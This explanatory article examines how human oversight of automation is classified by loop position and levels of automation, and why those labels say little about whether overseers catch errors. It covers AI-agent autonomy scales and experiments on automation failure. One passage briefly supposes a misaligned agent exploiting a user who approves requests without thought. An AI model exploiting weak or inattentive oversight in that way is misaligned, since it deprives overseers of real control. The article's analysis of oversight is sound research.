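# Why a human's position in the decision loop says little about oversight quality

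## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "level of automation" mean?

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. The person who does this is the overseer. Pilots oversee autopilots, plant operators oversee reactors, and programmers now oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. People who design or regulate oversight usually describe it either by where the person stands in relation to a "loop" or by the system's number on a scale of automation.

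A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a web shop's payment software can supervise it in different ways. The agent, the task and the possible mistakes are the same in each case: the agent will read files, edit them, run tests and perhaps change a database. If the programmer has to approve or refuse each command at a permission prompt before it runs, the programmer is usually said to be in the loop. A programmer who lets the agent run commands unprompted but watches the screen with a stop key in reach is on the loop. One who starts the agent, goes home and looks at the result in the morning is out of the loop.

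### Supervisory control

The idea behind the numbered scales is older than the talk of loops and came from a practical problem in space flight. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered how an operator on Earth could direct a mechanical hand on the Moon or beyond. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get to the Moon and back, so an operator who steers the hand directly sees each movement only after it has happened. The operator also sees the surroundings poorly. To get around the delay, they proposed that the operator send goals and leave the detailed movements to a computer at the remote site.

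Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then applied the idea to undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of vehicles with sensors and manipulators, used for jobs such as searching the sea bed and recovering objects. It also examined how the operator's control changes with the degree of automation, and the best-known scale of automation comes from this report.

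By the 1980s supervisory control was a research field. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the strict definition, in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and actuators. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed action and report back in summary. The simplest example in the paper is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. At the complex end are nuclear plants, where automatic safeguards respond to extreme faults, and operators take the follow-up actions and manage milder failures themselves.

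In all these settings, the supervisor works through a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result in order to plan better. The programmer with the coding agent goes through the same cycle, though the three ways of running the agent leave very different amounts of room for monitoring and intervening. Sheridan and Hennessy describe this work as more intermittent than continuous, and as relying more on thinking than on hand and eye. Because the system is complex and acts partly on its own, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything in it at once.

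### Ten levels and four stages

The scale developed from this research has ten levels. The table paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation for American air traffic controllers. The last column follows from the wording of each level.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything | No action |
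| 2 | Lays out the full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends a single option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Leaves the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | The action goes ahead |
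| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

A coding agent with permission prompts is at level 5. An agent that runs while the programmer watches is at level 6 if each command appears on the screen for a few seconds before it runs, and closer to level 7 if the command appears as it runs. An agent that works overnight and leaves a log for anyone who wants to read it is at level 8.

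The National Research Council held that the scale's ten levels best fit the selection of decisions and actions, and that gathering information needs a separate scale. It described the levels as qualitative and relative, and did not intend them as an ordinal measure, so a system at level 8 is not "twice as automated" as one at level 4. It also tied the highest acceptable level to the risk of the task. A computer may hand an aircraft over to the next controller because the consequences are predictable. The effects of an instruction to a pilot are less certain, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly, so the Council wanted lower levels of automation for that task.

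Two years later Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens carried the separation further in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets four ratings instead of one.

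The coding agent shows why the profile is useful. Even with permission prompts switched on, the agent finds and reads the files, works out what is causing the fault, and picks the command by itself. The programmer only approves or rejects the command at the end of the third stage, and the agent then carries out an approved command automatically. Switching the prompts off changes the rating for selecting an action and leaves the other three almost unchanged. Researchers who want a single ranking instead use the degree of automation, which combines the level with the number of automated stages. It goes up when a machine takes over more of one stage or takes over a further stage.

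### In, on and out of the loop

The position terms are common largely because of their military use. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the terms have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the difference between them bears on whether a use of force is lawful. An early official use is in the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which laid out a path towards full autonomy for drones. In *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*, Computerwoche quoted the plan's forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, as aircraft began to assess situations and act on them within microseconds.

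Three years later, the campaign against such weapons gave the terms their standard definitions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says a human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. A human is on the loop if the weapon can do both by itself but a supervising operator can override it. A human is out of the loop if the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

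Even in this first setting, the labels did not match exactly. The US Defense Department issued its own directive on the subject in 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2013) compared the directive's terms with the campaigners'. The directive used "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for what the campaigners called a human-on-the-loop weapon. Its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with an operator on the loop as fully autonomous because it considered the supervision too limited to matter. It therefore had to judge the quality of the supervision, as well as the operator's position, to apply its own category.

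One person can also hold several positions at once. *Keeping the Human Involved*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the plans of Colonel Brandon Baker, then the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities. Baker wanted pilots to stop flying single drones from ground stations and take charge of fleets of small aircraft that largely fly themselves. He called this putting the man "on the loop". A human would still make decisions about airstrikes. People would therefore be on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing, and a single label for the aircraft would leave out one of those positions.

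### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by cause and effect instead of spatial position. Under their definitions, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it. The terms apply to any system output, from a credit score to a database command.

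The two differ in what happens if the overseer falls asleep. The agent with permission prompts stops at the next prompt and waits, while the agent that the programmer was only watching carries on.

Applying this test to the ten-level scale shows that the person's role changes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, which makes the person a gate. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time, which makes the person a switch. Baum and Laux point out that this is a change in the kind of causal role the person has, although the scale treats it as one more increment, the same size as the step from level 4 to level 5. It is the only place in the table above where the last column changes. Baum and Laux offer their distinction as a complement to the scale, and the two do fit together, since the level shows how much authority the machine has and the distinction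 shows what happens if the person does nothing.

A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, because the output still waits for it. An overseer who watches, finds nothing wrong and doesn't intervene has no causal effect on that particular output, but the watching still matters because the overseer would have intervened if the output had been faulty. A person's role also depends on which process is being considered. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. For emergency braking, the driver is neither while the car is moving, because the braking is over before anyone could respond, though the driver may have been able to adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand.

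That last possibility belongs to another part of their scheme, where they distinguish three points at which a person on the loop can make corrections.

- **Synchronous** involvement takes place during the action. The programmer watches the coding agent and presses the stop key before a bad command takes effect.
- **Asynchronous** involvement comes after it. The programmer reads the log the next morning and changes the agent's instructions, which improves later runs and does nothing for the one that went wrong.
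- **Anticipatory** involvement comes in advance, through limits. Before starting the agent, the programmer bars it from the live customer database, and revises that limit later in the light of what the agent has done.

Human involvement is synchronous if a correction can still come before the output takes effect, however many hours pass, and asynchronous if it can't. If the agent's overnight edits sit in a separate copy of the software until morning, a programmer who reviews them at nine o'clock can still keep them out of the shop. Baum and Laux would call this synchronous involvement with latency. Anticipatory limits differ from ordinary design choices in that somebody can revise them while the system is in service.

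On this account, the programmer who went home may still have a corrective role, such as setting limits the evening before or reading a log the morning after. As a position, "out of the loop" means only that no person has a role while the system runs.

### Terms from human-factors research

The same phrase has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the "out-of-the-loop problem" concerns a person who is present and responsible but has lost track of what the system is doing. This problem is part of the background to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which reports an experiment on operators who share a task with automation to varying extents. A programmer who has clicked "approve" forty times without reading is in the loop by position but may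 well be out of the loop in this sense.

Three other terms describe what such a person has lost, or how they lost it. *Situation awareness* is knowing the current state of a system, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. For the programmer, that means knowing which files the agent has changed, whether the changes touch the payment code, and which command will probably come next. *Complacency* is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when the programmer accepts the agent's diagnosis of the fault without opening the error log. Sheridan and Hennessy had already observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whatever its actual record. An operator who distrusts a system may spend much time checking its low-level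 functions, which is the opposite of complacency.

### Oversight quality

None of these terms measures whether the overseer does any good. Baum and Laux come close by defining a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. They reserve the term for a corrective role, so clicking "approve" on every decision does not by itself make someone an overseer. But they accept that one person can be both a required step in the process and its overseer. Most programmers at a permission prompt are both, because the agent can't proceed without their click and their employer expects them to catch its mistakes.

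*Oversight quality* is how far the overseer's involvement reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, net of any harm it adds. In principle, one can measure it by comparing the same system on the same tasks with and without the overseer. Baum and Laux warn that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", but this comparison doesn't need one.

Suppose that a thousand unattended runs of the coding agent would destroy ten customer databases. With a programmer at the permission prompt, only four of those losses still occur. In another run, however, the programmer refuses a harmless command halfway through a change to the database, and the half-finished change destroys data that the agent would have left intact. The programmer has therefore halved the number of losses, from ten to five. Severity also matters, so the programmer would have reduced the total harm by less than half if the five remaining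 losses were the largest ones. Delay also counts as harm when waiting does damage, for instance when customers are being charged twice and the repair is waiting for someone to answer the prompt.

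## What does a position or a level leave unsaid?

Before a programmer can stop a coding agent from deleting a customer database, four things have to happen. The system has to show the programmer the command before it takes effect. The programmer has to recognise the command as harmful and then do something about it, and what the programmer does has to work in time. Any of these steps can fail, so the share of harmful actions that an overseer prevents is a product of four chances:

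share prevented = *s* × *d* × *a* × *t*

- *s* is the chance that the system shows the overseer a harmful action before it takes effect.
- *d* is the chance that the overseer recognises the action as harmful, given that the system has shown it.
- *a* is the chance that the overseer acts, given that he or she has recognised the harm.
- *t* is the chance that the overseer's act works in time.

Each factor after the first is conditional on the one before, which affects how it should be measured. A programmer watching a screen may see mostly the slow and conspicuous mistakes, because the fast ones are over before they appear. This programmer's *d* should be estimated from those visible mistakes, since a test on all kinds of mistakes would probably put it too low.

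The formula covers only part of oversight quality. It leaves out any harm that the overseer adds, the size of each loss, and any benefit from limits that the programmer sets beforehand.

An approval gate fully determines only *s*, which is 1 if every command waits at a prompt. The gate also helps with *t*, because a refused command does not run, although the agent may find another command that does the same damage. It does not determine *d*, which depends on the programmer's skill and attention, what the prompt displays and the kind of mistake.

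The figures in this table are invented, to show how much can depend on *d*.

| Arrangement | *s* | *d* | *a* | *t* | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, programmer barely reads the prompts | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Watcher with a stop key | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 30% |
| Gate, programmer recognises most bad commands | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The watcher fails to notice four in ten harmful actions and is sometimes too slow to stop others, but still prevents twice as many as the programmer in the first row. The first and third rows have the same position and level of automation, but their results differ by a factor of more than five.

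The same arithmetic also gives the best case for gates. If the watcher moved to a permission prompt and kept the same *d* and *a*, the share prevented would rise from 30% to 63%. The gain disappears if approving command after command pushes *d* below about a third. Whether a gate improves oversight therefore depends largely on how it affects the overseer's ability to recognise errors, which the definition of a gate does not specify.

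### One system at several levels

Critics of levels reached similar conclusions through different arguments. The best-known official rejection is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board's task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Defense Department had funded. It found that the levels were of little help to designers and recommended that the Department abandon them.

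One of the Board's reasons was that a mission has many functions, some running at the same time, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently. One aircraft can therefore be at several levels at once, as in the Air Force's plans for drones that largely fly themselves, and the mix can change between take-off and landing. The Board wanted designers to ask instead which mental tasks the computer shares with the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and how this changes during a mission. It also wanted them to state trade-offs openly, such as when a system gives more precise results in familiar situations but is more brittle in new ones.

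The Board's purpose limits how widely its verdict applies. It wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and it thought that talk of levels fed fears of machines acting without bounds. It was judging a tool for designing and buying unmanned vehicles, and did not measure how many errors supervisors caught. But its point about simultaneous levels doesn't depend on that purpose, and airlines had run into the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written fixed levels into their cockpit policies. Pilots could select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the combinations did not form a single order from low to high. Those airlines dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

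Even a single process can be described as having a human in two different positions, depending on where someone draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the line as an automated system plus a separate human check, or as one system with a human in the loop. The inspector rejects the same products either way. Manheim and Homewood think the choice still matters because it can affect how the company manages the line. But redrawing the boundary does not change the product *s* × *d* × *a* × *t*.

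### Ranks that do not line up

The four-stage model allows each stage of work to be rated separately, which solves part of this problem. But comparing two systems then means combining the ratings again, usually into a degree of automation. This gives a clear order when one system is at least as automated as the other at every stage.

A single level of automation doesn't clearly rank two systems when each is more automated than the other in a different function. Suppose one coding agent diagnoses a fault and chooses the repair on its own, but asks before running anything. Another runs commands without asking, but only commands that the programmer wrote in advance. The first is more automated in analysis and the second in action. The first needs an overseer who can judge a diagnosis, while the second needs one who noticed, when writing the commands, what could go wrong.

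Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, written in response to the Defense Science Board, trace the problem to two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, or how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness, or how far people let it act without outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than the agency permitted, because a failure would have been so expensive, and a large team of engineers directed them closely. A single scale of autonomy can't show that a machine is both capable and tightly controlled. A machine with wide freedom and little competence most needs a capable overseer, but a high rank on the scale doesn't distinguish it from a machine competent enough for the freedom it has.

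According to War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, writers on military robots often set out levels of autonomy, but their levels rarely agree. A label such as "Level 3" therefore means little unless the writer names the scale.

### Dividing the work and depending on each other

A level describes who does what. Bradshaw and colleagues object that this encourages designers to think they can hand a task to a machine without changing the rest of the job. But the person gets new work, such as following what the machine is doing and judging when to distrust it, and whether they can do this depends on what the machine reveals about itself. Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the article, developed the point in 2018 with Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich. They proposed that designers begin with interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other to do their parts,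 before deciding how much to automate.

Partly automated cars show what goes wrong when a level only divides the work. On the scale of the engineering society SAE International, a Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed. The driver does the rest of the driving, supervises the system and takes over immediately whenever necessary. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, compare the driver to a member of a two-person team in which only the other person has the instructions. The driver may have to finish the job at any moment, without notice, and will be blamed if it fails.

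In terms of the formula, Level 2 makes the driver responsible for recognising errors and reacting to them, but it includes no estimate of how often a driver will succeed at either. Canellas and Haga also quote the standard's explanation that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended. A car is at Level 2 if its maker designed it for a supervising driver, regardless of how drivers behave.

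Canellas and Haga go further and hold the levels partly responsible for fatal crashes, which is harder to establish. Their opinion piece draws on decades of research into how badly people monitor automation, and that research does make such crashes foreseeable. But a car with the same features and no level number would leave the driver with the same awkward set of tasks. A weaker charge is that the numbering may have made the arrangement look more thought-out than it was.

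Manheim and Homewood also object to the loop itself. They link levels of autonomy to the observe-orient-decide-act loop of John Boyd, an American military strategist. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed, and it holds most of the complexity in Boyd's original account. Levels deal mainly with who decides and who acts, but the familiar failures of supervision, such as losing track of the situation or trusting the system too much, are mainly failures to orient. A programmer at a permission prompt makes the decision but may have skipped the orienting that would make it worth anything. Manheim and Homewood call such approval a veneer when the person only confirms what the computer has already determined. They accept that a well-designed human role in the loop can give effective control, provided someone makes a substantive argument for how it does so.

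This objection is stronger against the "in the loop" labels than against the four-stage model, which has a separate rating for analysing information. But that rating describes only how much of the analysis the machine does, so a machine that does all of it gets the same rating whether it explains its analysis well or not at all.

### The dispute of 2018

A special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* collected these complaints. David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment on levels with Mica Endsley, wrote the lead paper, and other specialists replied. The trade publication EE World listed some of the conceptual criticisms that Kaber noted: that designers should not use some levels at all, that levels do not specify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question.

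Kaber nevertheless wanted to repair the scheme by describing each level in much more detail, including how people tend to respond to it in normal operation and when something goes wrong. He tried this on the SAE scale, and gave the driver of a Level 3 car more to do than SAE does, particularly in navigating, monitoring and intervening. If the repair worked, each level would come with an estimate of something like *d*.

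Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that finer detail could fix the levels, because they suspected that the concept itself was at fault. By their account, Kaber admitted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but kept the levels because they were convenient and researchers had nothing better to offer designers. They replied that a convenient model that predicts poorly is no help with a safety-critical system, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They also described a 2014 workshop on automated drilling for oil and gas, where a technical group had spent several meetings on the published levels. When the group's speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, though these were engineers who had tried to apply the scheme. Experiments are needed to settle whether levels predict performance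 at all, and critics and defenders also interpret those differently.

Thomas Sheridan, who introduced the ten levels with William Verplank in 1978, was among those who replied. Canellas and Haga quote him as saying that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He also doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing functions between people and machines, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

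The disclaimer fits the original scale better than it fits some later work. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and a colleague offered their model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated". That is less than a prescription, since the designer still has to weigh the consequences, but it is easy to see why engineers expected the levels to be more than a vocabulary.

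*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises several of the other replies that bear on oversight. Neelam Naikar argued that a level describes who does a task but not who *can* do it, which matters to an overseer whose job is to take over. Missy Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. John Lee wanted designers to map the whole network of people and machines in which an automated system works. Kaber himself assigned the original levels to the start of a project, when designers sketch which functions a person or a machine could feasibly perform, and other methods to detailed design, testing and operation.

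### User roles for AI agents

Since then, developers of AI agents have gained their own scales. The most relevant here, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work runs | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on request | Direct everything; the agent's suggestions wait for approval |
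| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without a way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords, approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything | Read the logs, or shut the agent down with an emergency switch |

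This improves on a bare rank in two ways. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user at every step. They also specify the user's means of control, and the last column of the table gives useful information about *a* and *t*. An observer whose only control is an off-switch may hesitate to use it over a small error, because doing so ends all the agent's work.

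The older problems remain. A coding agent that plans its own repair but asks before every command resembles level 4 in its planning and level 1 in its approvals. The level names are also easy to confuse with those of other scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes an earlier one in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, both names describe the human's role, with the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3.

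Another weakness of Level 4 is that the approver sees only the actions for which the agent asks permission. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential, so even *s* is uncertain here. If the agent asks about only half of its harmful actions, the approver can prevent at most half of them, even by reading every request carefully. Feng and colleagues also leave open how to keep users from approving requests without thought, and how to stop a misaligned agent (one whose aims conflict with the user's) from exploiting a user who has stopped paying attention.

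They give a case in which the level makes little difference to risk. A safety framework might rate a level 5 agent as more dangerous than a level 4 agent because only the level 5 agent can earn money entirely by itself. But they point out that if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to earn money, the two carry similar risks.

Their proposed test would not detect this. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the user gives approvals and rejections, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level. An agent that waits for permission would stall in the first round, so the test can reveal an approval gate. But the test measures the least help the agent needs to complete its tasks. An agent that repairs the payment software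 but damages the customer records in the process could pass, unless the task's scoring included those records.

That matters when people use the levels as evidence of safety. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. A developer might then cite a level 3 certificate to argue that an agent is safe for high-stakes work because it consults the user before acting. The developer would still need to show that the user would notice a bad plan. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, has already adopted the five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. This is a sensible default, because users who are rarely involved have fewer chances to catch an error. But it would be a mistake to relax other safeguards for a level 4 agent merely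 because somebody approves its actions.

### What the schemes are for

Defenders of levels claim less for them than many critics assume. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the degree of automation as a model of a trade-off in which, roughly, more automation helps while the system works but leaves the person worse placed when it fails. Wickens also argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The model would help a designer decide early how much to automate, with the failure case in mind, and it can do so without describing a particular overseer on a particular day.

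Endsley's defence directly addresses the complaint about *d*. *From Here to Autonomy* describes a conundrum in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less able they are to take over. If so, the level is one of the *causes* of *d*, and someone who knows the level knows something about oversight. Her model of human oversight treats the level as one of several design choices, alongside the interface and the factors that affect attention and trust. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* also presents the level as a choice that designers make for each function and that can change over time.

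Another, simpler defence is that people need words for these arrangements. SAE describes its levels as a taxonomy for clear communication and states that they impose no requirements. More recently, in *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn and colleagues paired levels of automation with diagrams of how a team of people and machines shares its work, and presented the two together as a shared language. If a regulator, an engineer and a buyer all know that an agent asks before it acts, they at least have a common starting point for discussing it.

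Position is a better indicator of oversight than any of these, because oversight requires some causal role. An overseer who cannot withhold a needed approval, interrupt the process or influence its limits will prevent nothing, however alert and expert they are. In the formula, a zero for any factor makes the product zero. The label "out of the loop" can therefore rule out human intervention while the system runs, and "in the loop" shows that intervention is possible.

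This defence weakens some of the criticisms. A vocabulary doesn't have to tell engineers what to build. A system can also operate at several levels at once without causing a problem for someone who rates each function separately, as Endsley does, though this gives up the single number that made the scale attractive. The problem of order is also manageable, as long as nobody ranks two systems when each rates higher than the other on some function.

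The criticism about interdependence still holds, and Endsley largely concedes it, since she adds the interface, attention and trust to her model because the level is not enough by itself. The objection to treating a level as evidence that an overseer will catch errors also holds. Even if more automation lowers *d* on average, two programmers at the same prompt with the same agent can still differ as widely as the first and third rows of the invented example. To find out which kind of programmer it employs, a company needs a test that contains real errors.

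## Does the level of automation predict how people cope when automation fails?

Endsley's defence of levels of automation rests largely on experiments in which people do a task with a certain amount of automation, the automation stops working, and the experimenters measure how well people carry on alone. If those who had more automation do worse, the level of automation carries some information about oversight.

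In an early experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that works out advice from stored rules. Depending on the condition, the system gave no help, gave advice, acted once the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or was fully automated. When it failed, participants who had relied on it took longer to decide than those who had worked without it, and those who had used full automation fared worst. They had taken in the facts but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people had been passively watching a machine make decisions instead of working them out themselves.

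Endsley and Kaber (1999) used ten levels of automation and a faster task, in which thirty participants cleared moving targets from a screen. The levels differed in whether the person or the computer watched the display, came up with options, chose one and carried it out. Participants did best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked, but this made recovery harder when it broke down. Situation awareness was higher when the computer chose the option, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation from the first experiment.

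### The lumberjack effect

Small experiments can disagree by chance, and these two also used different tasks and different levels of automation. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They tested whether a higher level of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, a trade-off Wickens later defended. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

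The meta-analysis first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0 and automated conditions from 1 upwards. This ranking was possible because none of the 18 experiments compared a system that was more automated at an early stage of the work with one that was more automated at a later stage.

The meta-analysis then ranked the same conditions by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. It had to rely on ranks alone because the original papers rarely reported how large their effects were.

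Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. To calculate it, one goes through every pair of conditions in an experiment:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂))

*C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher result, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower result. *N* is the total number of pairs, *T*₁ is the number that tie on automation, and *T*₂ is the number that tie on the result. Tau is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they show no overall tendency to agree or disagree.

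Suppose an experiment has three conditions with different levels of automation. After the automation fails, people from the most automated condition do significantly worse than people from the other two, who don't differ. The more automated condition does worse in two of the three pairs of conditions, and the third pair is tied, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.82.

The last step was to average the taus, weighting each experiment equally. The table gives the averages and the number of experiments with positive and negative taus.

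| Measure | Experiments | Higher with more automation | Little or no relation | Lower with more automation | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the firmest result. The costs to performance after a breakdown and to situation awareness are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but they vary widely between experiments. For performance after a breakdown, taus from individual experiments range from −1 to +0.33. Endsley's 1995 experiment has a tau of −0.84 for both measures, while Endsley's 1999 experiment has a tau of almost exactly zero for performance after a breakdown and +0.60 for situation awareness.

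The statistical evidence for the costs is also weaker than it looks. The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible when theory predicts a direction, but the p-values were 0.031 for performance after a breakdown and 0.049 for situation awareness. A two-sided test would double both, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05. Manual conditions also counted as rank 0, so an experiment can show a strong correlation because manual work differs from automated work, even if the automated levels don't differ from one another.

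The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. Some researchers had hoped that intermediate levels would avoid these drawbacks, and the 1995 experiment suggested that such levels would keep people involved with little loss of performance.

### The step from analysis to action

The meta-analysis found one step on the scale where the trade-off seemed much steeper, from automation that gathers and analyses information to automation that also selects an action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this step, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is probably because people remember and understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it.

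This finding is the most useful for a designer but has the weakest support. Only two of the six experiments have a figure for performance after a breakdown (−0.82 and −1), and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The comparison was also made only after the main results were known.

A coding agent picks its own commands with or without permission prompts, so both arrangements are past the step where automation starts choosing actions. If the finding holds, the strongest predictor in the meta-analysis therefore doesn't distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A programmer who reads the agent's diagnosis and then writes the repair would be working before that step.

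Designers may also automate a decision when they meant only to support it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that this often happens with AI tools, and that the person can end up as a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. They base this on how such tools work and do not report a new test of the step from support to automation.

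### Crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on tasks that a newcomer could learn in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four that tested other participants and found that the tau values were mostly 0. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and its tau was 0.

A zero here is weak evidence of no effect, since any difference that isn't statistically significant counts as a tie. One of the four experiments, on planning drone routes, had six participants. The air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without one, but this also counted as a tie because the p-value was 0.14. The better conclusion from these four experiments is that hardly anyone had tested the prediction on professionals.

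*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) uses data from a full-scope simulator, a working copy of a nuclear power plant's control room. Eight crews of licensed operators worked with a computerised procedure system, which leads operators through the plant's written procedures and can send commands to the equipment. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

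In every run, the crew began by testing the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. The test took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves, which control the larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to the next step. The crew was supposed to close off the leak with a separate block valve. The experimenters then introduced another fault and finally an automatic reactor shutdown, both of which made the stuck valve relevant again.

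The crews handled the failure about equally well in all four conditions. Their response times and workload did not differ significantly, and their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning advised practitioners to be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections to treating the study as a test of the lumberjack effect. The most important is that the failure was in a valve, while the automated procedure system kept working as designed. A better aid for managing faults might well improve fault management as long as the aid itself works, so the lumberjack effect would not predict worse performance in this case.

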